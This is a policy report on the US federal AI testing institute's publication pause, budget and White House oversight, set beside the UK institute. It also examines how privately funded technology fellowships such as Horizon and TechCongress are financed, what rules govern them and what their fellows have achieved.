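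Khanna's letter says that the institute has also stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat Chinese government propaganda or censor their answers, although the AI Action Plan told it to study this and publish "as appropriate". The summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment supports this claim, since it covers capabilities, safeguards and security but not political content. The Kimi K3 study is weaker evidence because it was only about hacking. The institute's December 2025 recruitment notice listed "measuring foreign political bias in models" among its projects, but by September 2026 no team's description mentioned it.

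Republicans had objected before Khanna did. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking the White House to let the institute publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

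The pause also affects how the public learns what the institute thinks of American models. After Commerce restricted Anthropic's new models over their hacking abilities, Anthropic announced that the institute's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Commerce lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. The researchers may well have held that view, but the public had only Anthropic's account of it.

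### Money and staff compared with the UK institute

Three figures are cited for the US institute's budget, and all are correct, but they cover different things. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on all its AI research and measurement in the 2026 financial year. Only $10 million of that was for the institute, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. The third figure, about $15 million, adds $5 million to the institute's share, which is half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund that the institute is spending over two years.

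Comparisons with the UK also differ because they use different figures for the US budget. At $1.30 to the pound, the UK institute's £66 million is about $86 million. The Associated Press compared the British budget with the $10 million and put the American budget at about an eighth of the size. Transformer included the loan in the US figure and put the British budget at almost six times the American one.

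| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million (about $86 million) |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK total | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Head in late 2026 | NIST's director, acting | Henry de Zoete, since August 2026 |
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Cabinet Office |
| Who can take technical jobs | US citizens | People of almost any nationality |
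| Highest usual salary | $195,200 (general federal ceiling, 2025), before bonuses | £145,000 (about $189,000), including the allowance |
| Power to demand models | None | None |

Pay explains less of the difference than one might expect. The general federal pay ceiling is slightly above the top of the UK institute's scale, although an engineer in San Francisco can earn much more elsewhere and faces higher housing costs. The American institute's bigger problem is how many salaries it can afford. Forty people at the federal ceiling would cost $7.8 million before benefits, more than three-quarters of what Congress provided. The institute also has to pay for computing and travel, so it could fill its existing posts on this budget but not add many more.

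NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the administration requested an extra $17 million for AI in the 2027 financial year, part of it to expand the institute. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the institute would grow while NIST lost money and probably staff.

The smaller American team also has less public evidence of its work, such as credits in developers' system cards. Some of that gap could exist because its staff give developers their results in confidence. But companies were free to mention those results, as Anthropic did when they were favourable.

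### Reporting to the White House

The institute formally reports to NIST's director, but the White House has helped run it since about April 2026, when Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with Commerce, according to a Commerce official. The Information, a technology news site, reported this on 12 October, along with a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment.

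The Associated Press gave a more modest account in November. Two former officials told it that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. This could be a weaker version of the same plan, or an outsider's description of the same arrangement. Neither report names the three officials or says whether they have left the institute's payroll. Three is a small number, but the institute is also small, and Kratsios's own office has only about 33 posts, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

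Supporters of the move argue that it would bring the institute influence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. The handling of Anthropic's models supports this. The institute apparently tested one of them days before the government restricted it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which senior figures with access to the president settled among themselves. But Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House had made the institute's work one of the main ways to judge whether a new model was a step change. Both accounts can be true if officials rely on the institute for facts but decide how to respond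 without it.

The prospect of more money is a weaker argument, because Kratsios's office has a yearly budget of about $8 million, less than the institute's own. Congress would still have to provide any large increase.

Access to Kratsios and Cairncross also doesn't guarantee access to the person who decides. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took up Bessent's concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model and helped to reopen communication with the company. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. When officials compete in this way, each may discount findings from the others' staff.

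Critics worry that the White House could change or bury findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public's interest. There is already reason for concern, because Cairncross, one of the two officials who would supervise the staff, helped to impose the pause on publishing. The White House also reportedly removed Burns over a former employer, and an institute that tests frontier models can hardly avoid hiring from the companies that make them.

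Both of those things happened while the institute was formally part of NIST, so its place there had not protected it. Moving a few officials would reduce the institute's independence less than critics fear, because much of that independence was already gone. But there is little sign so far that White House involvement has made the institute more influential, and the known effects on its staffing and publications have been bad.

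Britain's experience suggests that technical staff can work close to the head of government and still speak publicly. The UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026, and a few months later the prime minister published its warning about AI and read part of it to MPs. By then the institute had a permanent director and had kept publishing its research. The American institute could work in much the same way from inside the White House if it had a permanent director and could publish its research, but at present that depends on the goodwill of the officials who took both away.

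### Bills to give the institute a basis in law

Congress has never written the institute's duties into law, so a president or commerce secretary can rename it, redirect it or close it without a vote. Obernolte wants to make it a permanent part of NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in the last week of June 2026, would write the institute's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more funding, but House rules stopped them from going above a limit set by the Appropriations Committee.

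Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, told Transformer that this bill would let the US institute do what it already does, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Legal permanence might also help it recruit, since candidates would have less reason to fear that it would disappear.

The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for the institute, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors to examine frontier models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Most Democrats found that part too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since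 tried to pass parts of it separately.

Some lawmakers want to move the institute to another department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling an American company that its model is unsafe. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and supercomputers, while the State Department and the Pentagon know more about diplomacy and military uses. The AI Security and Innovation Act would commission a study of whether the institute should leave NIST, but the study would only consider moving it to another part of Commerce or making it a separate agency within the department.

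The bills, as Transformer describes them, would protect the institute's existence better than its independence. Transformer mentions no right to publish assessments and no limit on the White House's power to replace the director, the two areas where the institute lost the most in 2026. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democratic committee chairs could then add such protections, though President Trump could veto the bills.

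## Who pays for the placements, and whether funders gain influence

Taxpayers fund the two government institutes, but private donors pay for Horizon's and TechCongress's fellows, some of whom help write AI legislation. Horizon's largest known donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple have funded much work on catastrophic risks from AI, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics object that donors with strong views on AI law, and sometimes a financial stake in it, are paying the staff who work on it.

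### Where Horizon's money comes from

Open Philanthropy, through which the couple did most of their giving, paid for the first fellowship round in 2022. According to its own record, the total of $2,869,940 covered grants to the 15 fellows and to some of their host organisations, plus the cost of running the programme. The Washington Examiner calls this money Horizon's seed funding, but little or none of it appears in Horizon's accounts.

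Horizon's first large grant was $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The Examiner dates it to 2023, but Horizon had the money by the end of 2022. Its 2022 tax return, which the nonprofit database Civic Intelligence reproduces, shows $11.8 million in the bank on 31 December and income of $11,937,990. That is exactly the Good Ventures grant plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

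The public copy of the return withholds donors' names, but another line confirms the size of the grant. To test whether a charity has broad public support, the tax form counts each large donor's gifts only up to 2 per cent of the total. Horizon excluded $11,599,230 under this rule, which is the amount it would have to exclude if a single donor gave $11,837,990. Good Ventures therefore provided about 99 per cent of Horizon's first-year income.

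Horizon later received money through more channels. Grantable, a database that compiles grants from funders' tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024.

| Source | Recorded grants, 2022 to 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $11.9 million | 40% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
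| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 21% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | 11% |
| Daffy and Morgan Stanley charitable funds | $0.3 million | 1% |
| Four other grantmakers | $0.5 million | 2% |

None of the 11 funders is a technology company. But those in the second to fifth rows, which provided 59 per cent of the money, mainly manage donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to the sponsoring organisation, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The public filing names the sponsoring organisation but not the donor. The National Philanthropic Trust listed the purpose of its $7.5 million grant to Horizon as "health".

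Outsiders can't tell whether these grants came from Moskovitz and Tuna, from employees of AI companies, or from people with no connection to either, so the couple's 40 per cent is a minimum. Horizon told the Examiner that its many donors "span the ideological spectrum", which may be true, but no one can confirm it from the public filings.

The table is more reliable on who gave than on when they gave. The recorded grants slightly exceed the contributions Horizon reported over the three years. The Silicon Valley grant, which Grantable dates to 2022, is also larger than Horizon's income for 2022 and 2023 minus the Good Ventures money. Funders use different financial years, which may explain some of the mismatch.

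These filings stop in 2024, before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, so they don't show what it has given Horizon under its new name. Horizon probably depends less on any one donor's next donation than it did at the start, because it ended 2024 with $19.9 million in net assets, almost four times what it spent that year.

### What a cohort costs

For the 2026 cohort, Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists a salary of $113,000, $15,000 for health care, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for relocation. A full fellow costs up to $134,000 a year, so 35 would cost at most about $4.7 million. The total is lower if the cohort includes junior fellows, who cost less than half as much for their first six-month term.

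*Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists rates for 2027 that raise the cost of a full fellow to as much as $153,000. A cohort of 35 would then cost up to $5.4 million, and each senior fellow would add at least $60,000.

Staff and training are additional costs. Open Philanthropy's total for 2022 was about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to host organisations. Horizon spent $5.2 million on all its programmes in 2024, including about $800,000 on the six staff members whose pay Grantable lists. Direct payments to the 2026 fellows alone could come close to that $5.2 million, so Horizon's budget has probably grown considerably.

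This is a small sum by the standards of Washington lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, 2023). A cohort at 2026 rates costs about 7 per cent of that. But fellows work inside the member's office and may write the memo the member reads before a meeting that a lobbyist had to request. Critics could fairly say that a dollar spent on a fellowship therefore buys more influence than a dollar spent on lobbying.

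### TechCongress and AAAS

TechCongress has stricter published rules on funding. It says it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, and that no funder provides more than 20 per cent of its budget. Funders have no influence over which fellows it chooses, how it trains them or where they work. It also avoids candidates with narrow policy agendas, and says its standards go beyond what congressional ethics rules require.

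These rules do not keep TechCongress's funding entirely separate from Horizon's, because Horizon also makes grants. Impala, another database of tax filings, lists Horizon grants of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, but does not give their purposes. The TechCongress grant may have paid for training, since a partner organisation trained Horizon's congressional fellows in 2023. The grant is not evidence that TechCongress broke its own 20 per cent cap. Even if all $240,000 arrived in one year, a budget of $1.2 million would have kept it within the cap, and stipends for 15 fellows cost about that much.

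AAAS accepted company money for its 2023 AI cohort. Politico reported in December 2023 that the sponsors were Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. All five sell AI products or the chips and computing power behind them, so they had a direct commercial interest in the bills that the six fellows' offices were considering. The companies gave the money to AAAS rather than to the fellows or the senators. This put an experienced organisation between the sponsors and the offices, but the sponsors still knew what kind of adviser they were paying for.

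### The case against the funders

Politico had published its main report on Open Philanthropy two months earlier, in October 2023. As Lazzaro summarises it, the organisation was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had just helped to propose a licensing system for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows were at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

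Heinrich and Rounds therefore each had two outside-funded advisers that autumn, one from Horizon and one from AAAS's company-sponsored cohort. Their offices handled some of the Senate's most important AI work, and private funders paid for much of their technical advice.

The funder also had links to the companies that a licensing law would cover. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted. Helen Toner, one of the three members of Horizon's board in 2022, was also on OpenAI's board. Such links don't prove loyalty, since Toner voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. Horizon's 2024 return no longer lists her.

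A donor can gain influence without instructing anyone if the programme it funds chooses people who already share its priorities, since they will tend to raise those subjects themselves. An adviser decides which experts to call, which risks to put at the top of a memo and which options to present as technically feasible, and often nobody else in the office knows enough to notice what is missing.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told reporters that it was a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put its own staff into Congress, where they might write the rules for their field. The Examiner applies this criticism to Horizon, but it fits the AAAS cohort better because companies helped pay for that cohort. The broader objection, that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, does apply to Horizon.

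Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to audit AI systems, argued that a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article in the right-wing magazine The New American. By her account, Open Philanthropy favoured licensing because the likely winners belonged to its own network.

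Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, gave Politico the opposite prediction. He argued that rules for frontier models would fall on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and give smaller developers an advantage, because their less powerful systems would be exempt. Which prediction is right depends on where a law sets the threshold and whether smaller companies later want to cross it. A start-up that never trains a frontier model would avoid the cost, while one that hoped to catch up with OpenAI would face it just as it was trying to grow. Congress has not passed a licensing law, so neither prediction has been tested at the federal level.

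Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former White House adviser, thought the network was directing lawmakers' attention to the wrong problems. He told Politico that people were pushing long-term risk as the only thing that mattered, and asked what evidence supported the claims and how likely the feared events were. His objection does not depend on whether donors own shares in AI companies. A Senate office has limited time for AI, and time spent on hypothetical catastrophes leaves less for discrimination or surveillance by systems already in use.

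That criticism is out of date in one respect, because frontier models' hacking abilities are no longer hypothetical. The Commerce Department temporarily restricted Anthropic's models because of those abilities in 2026. This doesn't settle the dispute in the donors' favor, since Venkatasubramanian was also asking who gets to set the agenda.

In 2025 the Examiner returned to the subject, this time focusing on export controls on AI chips, which many effective altruists support. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The Examiner found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mentioned export controls. One of them, while at the Bureau of Industry and Security, had studied whether the controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. The Examiner also noted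 that Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act.

The Examiner also traced personal connections. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, later ran RAND and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023 he told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. RAND has also hosted Horizon fellows, so people from the same small circle run the programme, advise it and host its fellows. People in a specialised field often know one another, and most of these links would exist without any plan, but they still make people in the circle less likely to challenge a shared assumption.

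Belief in serious AI risk explains the policies described in the 2023 and 2025 reports better than a desire by donors to make money for AI companies. Politico's sources feared rules that would protect the leading developers, while the Examiner described support for export controls, which cost Nvidia sales and which it has lobbied against. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that American firms are not short of advanced chips, which weakens one reason for the controls. That explanation answers part of the accusation of self-dealing, but not the objection that a few wealthy people can promote their beliefs by paying for public staff.

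### Do the host offices control the work?

Horizon's main reply is that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations supervise and direct everything its fellows do. This accurately describes the job. A senator can reject a fellow's advice, assign the fellow to something else or end the placement, and no published report shows a donor telling a fellow what to write.

Having the host direct a fellow's work is a weaker safeguard when the host lacks expertise, which is usually why it wanted a fellow. A legislative director can check whether a memo is clear and whether its proposal suits the member's politics, but it is much harder to check whether the memo has left out a cheaper technical option. The safeguard probably works best on big, visible choices, such as whether to support a bill, and worst on definitions and thresholds.

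Some of the first think tank hosts had even less independence. In 2022 Open Philanthropy funded some of the host organisations as well as the fellows, which gave those hosts their own reason to stay on good terms with the funder. The record does not list the hosts that received grants. Congressional offices are more independent, because a senator's political future depends far more on voters and party leaders than on a free adviser.

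Anyone who looked could find out who the fellows were, so Lazzaro goes too far in describing the operation as covert. In its call for a second cohort, posted on an effective altruism forum, Open Philanthropy (2022) listed most of the places where its first fellows worked and linked to their biographies. Its grants database also names all 15 fellows, including one with Senator Heinrich and another on a Senate Commerce subcommittee. But a voter reading about a senator's AI bill would have had little reason to look, and the senator's office did not have to mention the fellowship.

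### Does Horizon choose people who agree with its funders?

Horizon says it does not screen fellows for ideology, but early calls for applicants from its funder, Open Philanthropy, are harder to reconcile with that. In 2021, applicants had to explain how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. That August, Open Philanthropy answered questions about the programme and said it was "particularly excited" to support people who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biotechnology. It cited this as a difference between the programme and those of TechCongress and AAAS.

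The 2022 call was more explicit, listing "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" as the first of its three main criteria, ahead of aptitude for policy work and knowledge of technology. People chosen under that call began their placements in 2023, so Politico was probably writing about several of them.

People who agree that AI risk is a priority can still disagree about policies such as licensing, export controls or open-weight releases. The same call asked for people who could work well with colleagues they disagreed with, and welcomed applicants who were unsure about a government career. But Venkatasubramanian's complaint was about priorities, and the selection criteria support him on that point.

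Replying to Politico, Levine said that Horizon was separate from Open Philanthropy and had started the fellowship as a consultant until it could set up its own legal entity. He dismissed the idea that the funder had a say in screening, training or placement. That may have been accurate by October 2023. But Open Philanthropy had published the terms for the 2023 round under its own name, and a second year required agreement between the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy. Although Horizon's staff read the applications, the funder had set the criteria for choosing these fellows and reserved a say in how long they stayed.

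Horizon's current criteria are different. The 2027 call lists attitude, abilities and knowledge, but not sharing a funder's priorities. The evidence suggests that the programme at first selected for interest in its funder's concerns and later dropped the requirement, at least in public. The listed criteria don't show how graders weigh an applicant's views in practice.

Even a neutral grader can choose only among the people who apply. Open Philanthropy advertised the first two rounds on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Horizon asks a large network of contacts to suggest candidates. The 2027 call also appeared on general fellowship sites and at universities, which should widen the pool of applicants. People who think AI risk is overblown may still be less likely than those who worry about it to apply to a programme about AI and biotechnology.

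A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of views, and that some are sceptical of export controls and effective altruism. An anonymous claim is weak evidence, but the Examiner also noted that some fellows have published essays, which anyone can check, against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. Horizon has placed fellows with Republicans and Democrats, and at the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as at RAND. The essays and placements are good evidence that Horizon doesn't enforce a party line, but it's unclear how common the sceptics are because nobody has published a survey of fellows' opinions.

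### Would lobbyists fill the gap?

Defenders of the fellowships also ask who would advise Congress without them, since an office with no specialist on staff often has to take a company's word on technical questions. In its case to donors, Founders Pledge argues that Congress and the agencies already regulate AI and will do more of it, so the question is how well they do it. It says better technical knowledge protects against too much regulation as well as too little.

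This is the most persuasive reply for offices that could not otherwise afford a specialist. The company's lobbyist also has a conflict of interest, and it is larger than the adviser's because the lobbyist's job is to win. The argument is weaker for AAAS's 2023 cohort, because some of the companies that lobby on AI also helped pay for the independent advisers.

It also assumes that offices must choose between Horizon's donors and lobbyists, but they can get technical help without relying on a single large donor. They can take a TechCongress fellow, consult university researchers or Congressional Research Service staff, or hire someone. These options are limited because TechCongress is small and staff budgets are tight.

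### What the rules require

Three sets of rules affect outside-funded staff. All three deal with the organisation that pays the fellow but largely leave out the people who fund that organisation.

A charity such as Horizon must name its large donors to the Internal Revenue Service but can withhold their names from the public copy of its return. Private foundations have to list their grants, which is how the Good Ventures money became public. Donors who give through a donor-advised fund can stay anonymous in the public filings of both the fund's sponsor and the charity that receives the money. Horizon reported no lobbying on its 2022 return. That is consistent with placing fellows in Congress, because a fellow who drafts a bill for a senator is doing the senator's work. According to the return, Horizon also applies a conflict-of-interest policy when choosing fellows and provides the policy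 on request.

The criminal conflict-of-interest law for federal employees also applies to people on IPA assignments in the executive branch. It bars them from working on matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's. If Horizon is the employer, the law covers Horizon's finances, but not its donors' opinions or their shares in AI companies.

In its manual, the House Ethics Committee allows outside-funded fellowships that mainly serve to educate the fellow, and tells House offices not to assign fellows work that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. An office would clearly break that rule by having a fellow paid by a chipmaker draft a tax credit for chipmakers. It is much less clear whether an office breaks it by having a fellow paid by Horizon work on AI safety, since Horizon gains nothing financially and its donors gain only a policy they like.

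The Senate relies more on disclosure. Under Rule 41, when someone works in a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay, their supervisor must report the source and amount to the Ethics Committee. Full-time fellows who stay for more than 90 days in a year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. A report naming Horizon as the source would appear to satisfy the reporting requirement without identifying Horizon's own funders.

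### Possible remedies

The simplest change would be to make sponsors of congressional and agency fellows publish the names of their large donors, including those who give through donor-advised funds. Congress could make this a condition of hosting a fellow, or Horizon could do it voluntarily. Some donors would probably give less or stop, since people use donor-advised funds partly for privacy. But losing those donations seems reasonable for an organisation whose fellows work on legislation, and publishing the names would let Horizon prove its claim about the range of its donors.

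A cap such as TechCongress's would deal with dependence on a single funder as well as secrecy. Horizon would have far exceeded a 20 per cent limit in its first year. Public filings don't show whether it would meet that limit now, because the National Philanthropic Trust's $7.5 million, more than half of Horizon's 2024 income, may have combined gifts from several donors. A strict cap would also slow growth, since an organisation with one generous funder would have to find four more of similar size before it could spend all the money that funder offered.

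Recusal, where fellows stay off matters that affect their funders, is standard for financial conflicts and would answer Stretton's objection most directly. It would work for a fellow with one corporate sponsor, but AAAS's cohort had five. Their businesses cover chips, cloud computing and models, so recusal would have left the fellows very little AI policy to work on. Recusal would be even harder for Horizon's fellows, because its main known donors care about AI policy as a whole.

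Another option is to exclude people with recent ties to AI companies, such as Blumenthal's fellow from OpenAI. That would remove one kind of conflict of interest, but also many of the people who know how frontier models work. The White House's reported removal of Collin Burns from the US institute over his time at Anthropic shows how damaging a crude version of this approach can be. Barring new arrivals from matters involving their former employer for a year or two would be narrower and easier to defend.

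Congress could also pay for the advisers itself. At Horizon's 2026 rates, 20 full fellows would cost at most $2.7 million a year, a tiny fraction of the federal budget. The money could go to committees or to a shared technical office like the Office of Technology Assessment. Advisers would then not depend on a donor for their salary or its renewal. Some outside influence would remain, because Congress would be hiring from the same small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for AI companies or trained with Horizon.

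## What the pipelines have produced so far

Critics of the donors and defenders of the fellowships both assume that fellows make a difference. Testing that assumption requires separate evidence on four results. The evidence is good on how many people the programmes placed, fair on how many stayed in government or policy, patchy on what work they did, and very thin on which decisions changed because of them.

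### Placements and retention

The totals are reliable to within a few people, because programmes know whom they placed and outsiders can check many of the names. Christina You writes in *What I Learned From One Year Interning at TechCongress* that TechCongress released its first impact report in 2025, after placing 123 fellows in ten years. In December 2025, TechCongress put the number at 130, although no new cohort seems to have started between the two counts. The lower figure is probably right. Adding the 15 fellows of 2026 gives 138, which fits the "nearly 140" that Khan reported in June 2026.

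Retention is harder to measure, because each organisation decides who counts as having stayed. Founders Pledge reported that every fellow who had completed Horizon's programme had remained in "policy and public service roles". Horizon had placed just over 50 people at that point, and some were presumably still serving, so the 100 per cent rate covered a small number of people. In its call for 2027 fellows, which Binghamton University reproduces, Horizon puts the figure at over 90 per cent. Even if all of the roughly 80 fellows placed by January 2026 had finished when the call was published, at most about eight could have left such roles.

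Both rates include think tank jobs, and both record what fellows did when the fellowship ended, not where they were a few years later.

The number of TechCongress fellows retained could be about 35 or about 82, depending on the definition. If 35 of its 123 fellows moved into permanent jobs on congressional staffs, its conversion rate is about 28 per cent. But TechCongress has also said that more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. Elsewhere, it gives two-thirds as the share of alumni in "the public sector and social impact spaces", which could include charities and some companies.

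The 35 hires are the strongest evidence that offices value fellows, since an office that hires one spends money it could have used on someone else. Four of the five fellows hired in 2025 stayed with the office that had hosted them. Ilona Bodnar, for example, became a technical policy adviser to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, covering AI, quantum technology and cybersecurity. The fifth, Connor Sandagata, moved from Senator Mike Rounds's office to Senator Cynthia Lummis's, where he advises on AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Lummis's office had hosted a different fellow that year, so it had already seen a fellow's work when it hired him.

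### Work done and decisions changed

For the 2018 evaluation *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, David Shorr asked ten fellows what they had worked on. Seven had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six on hearings, five on meetings with visitors to the office, and only two on bills. Fellows and supervisors told Shorr that the meetings suited technologists especially well because they could tell when a visitor's technical claims were wrong.

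TechCongress credits its fellows with larger achievements, including managing the investigation into a Facebook whistleblower's allegations and "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports from Xinjiang. A bill needs majorities in both houses, so a fellow can do excellent work on it without being the reason it passed.

One fellow told Shorr that success in a congressional office meant "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for", so fellows' good work is hard to see from outside. Their memos usually stay within the office, whereas the two government institutes publish some of their tests.

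Fellows' own accounts are more specific. Crystal Grant, a geneticist, joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in 2020 and worked on three bills, none of which was introduced. She had more success with oversight. On TechCongress's blog, Grant writes that her research into the statistical methods of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention led the agency to correct its estimate of the COVID death risk for people of colour. The correction was a change in an agency decision, and someone with the office's letters and the agency's replies could check what led to it. Without those records, the claim rests on Grant's word, and other people may also have pressed the agency.

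Lars Erik Schönander, a fellow on the staff of the Senate Small Business Committee, searched public sources for companies with risky foreign ties in a federal research programme for small firms. Senator Joni Ernst then called out one company at a hearing. His account links his research to her remarks, but not to any change in which firms received money.

Some alumni have gone on to senior posts. Victoria Houed worked on COVID relief and internet access for Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and later became director of AI policy and strategy in the Commerce Department's Office of the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs. TechCongress counts $7 billion for internet access among her accomplishments as a fellow. Houed recalls being "in the room when that happened". This is good evidence that she had access, but Pelosi may well have wanted the money anyway.

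### Evaluations with nothing to compare

Travis Moore, TechCongress's founder, estimates that a fellow produces three times as much in the second year as in the first, nine times as much in the third and 27 times as much in the fourth. At those rates, one fellow who stayed for four years would produce as much as 40 who each left after one. The estimate appears in *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by Siegel Family Endowment, one of TechCongress's funders. Moore gives no data for these multiples, and he probably meant them as a vivid way of saying that it takes a long time to learn how Congress works.

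TechCongress had planned to send technologists back to industry after a year, but this belief still led it to start helping them find permanent jobs on Capitol Hill. In 2023 Moore counted just under 30 technologists on congressional staffs and wanted about 60 by 2026. TechCongress alumni alone can't have met that target by the end of 2025, because Congress had hired only 35 of them in total and some had probably left.

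Moore also argued that Congress had improved. The Senate Judiciary Committee held four technology hearings in the two years before Facebook's chief executive testified in 2018, and 11 between January and autumn 2023. He found members' exchanges with Sam Altman more thoughtful, too. But ChatGPT came out between those two periods, so Congress would surely have held more hearings on AI even without fellows. Comparing committees that hosted fellows with committees that didn't would be more informative, though the committees most interested in technology are also the most likely to ask for a fellow.

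Founders Pledge's evaluation of Horizon has the same gap, because it had no comparison group. All the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Founders Pledge acknowledged that it was "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on fellows' careers, but still called Horizon one of the best bets for donors in the field. That recommendation rests mostly on the placements, the team and the interviews. This evidence may be enough for a donor choosing between charities, but it can't show how many of the fellows would have reached Washington on their own.

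### How many would have entered anyway

The programmes' impact is still unknown, and selective admission makes it hard to measure. Horizon accepts fewer than one applicant in 25, and its graders look for an interest in policy work, so the people it picks are those most likely to build a policy career without help. A high retention rate may reflect good selection as much as the fellowship's effect.

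Fellows can't know what they would have done without the fellowship, and they have reason to be generous when asked about an organisation that paid them and introduced them to their employers. It is also uncertain what host offices would have done without a fellow. Some would have left the post unfilled, but others would have found the money to hire a specialist or taken a fellow from another programme.

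A made-up example shows how much a programme's effect depends on these unknowns. Suppose a programme helps 150 people move into policy, roughly the total Horizon gives for all its activities. Let *u* be the share of those people who would have entered policy unaided, and *h* the share of hosts that would have found a similar specialist anyway. If the two are unrelated, and the programme adds a specialist only when neither would have happened, it adds 150 × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *h*) people. The percentages below are assumptions, not estimates.

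| Would have entered unaided (*u*) | People added if no host would have found someone else (*h* = 0) | People added if a third of hosts would have (*h* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 |
| 50% | 75 | 50 |
| 80% | 30 | 20 |

The 150 moves could therefore mean 120 extra specialists or 20. Many people who had only a workshop or some career advice were probably already on their way into policy, so the lower rows are more plausible for them than for full fellows.

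The formula also leaves out timing. If half of the 150 would otherwise have entered a year later, the programme has given government and think tanks 75 additional years of specialists' work. That could be valuable in a field that changes as quickly as AI, even though a count of careers ten years later would show no effect.

### Following the applicants who missed out

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) estimates what fellows would have done without a fellowship by comparing them with finalists who reached the last stage but did not get an offer or a placement. It covers four American public service programmes: Foster America, Govern for America, the Public Rights Project and the federal Presidential Management Fellows Program. The researchers used public professional profiles to trace the careers of 2,141 people in 17 cohorts, for up to ten years before the application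 and nine years after it.

The analysis used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how much the rate of working in government changed among fellows and among finalists from before the programme to after it, rather than just the rates afterwards. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, such as a stronger record of public service among fellows.

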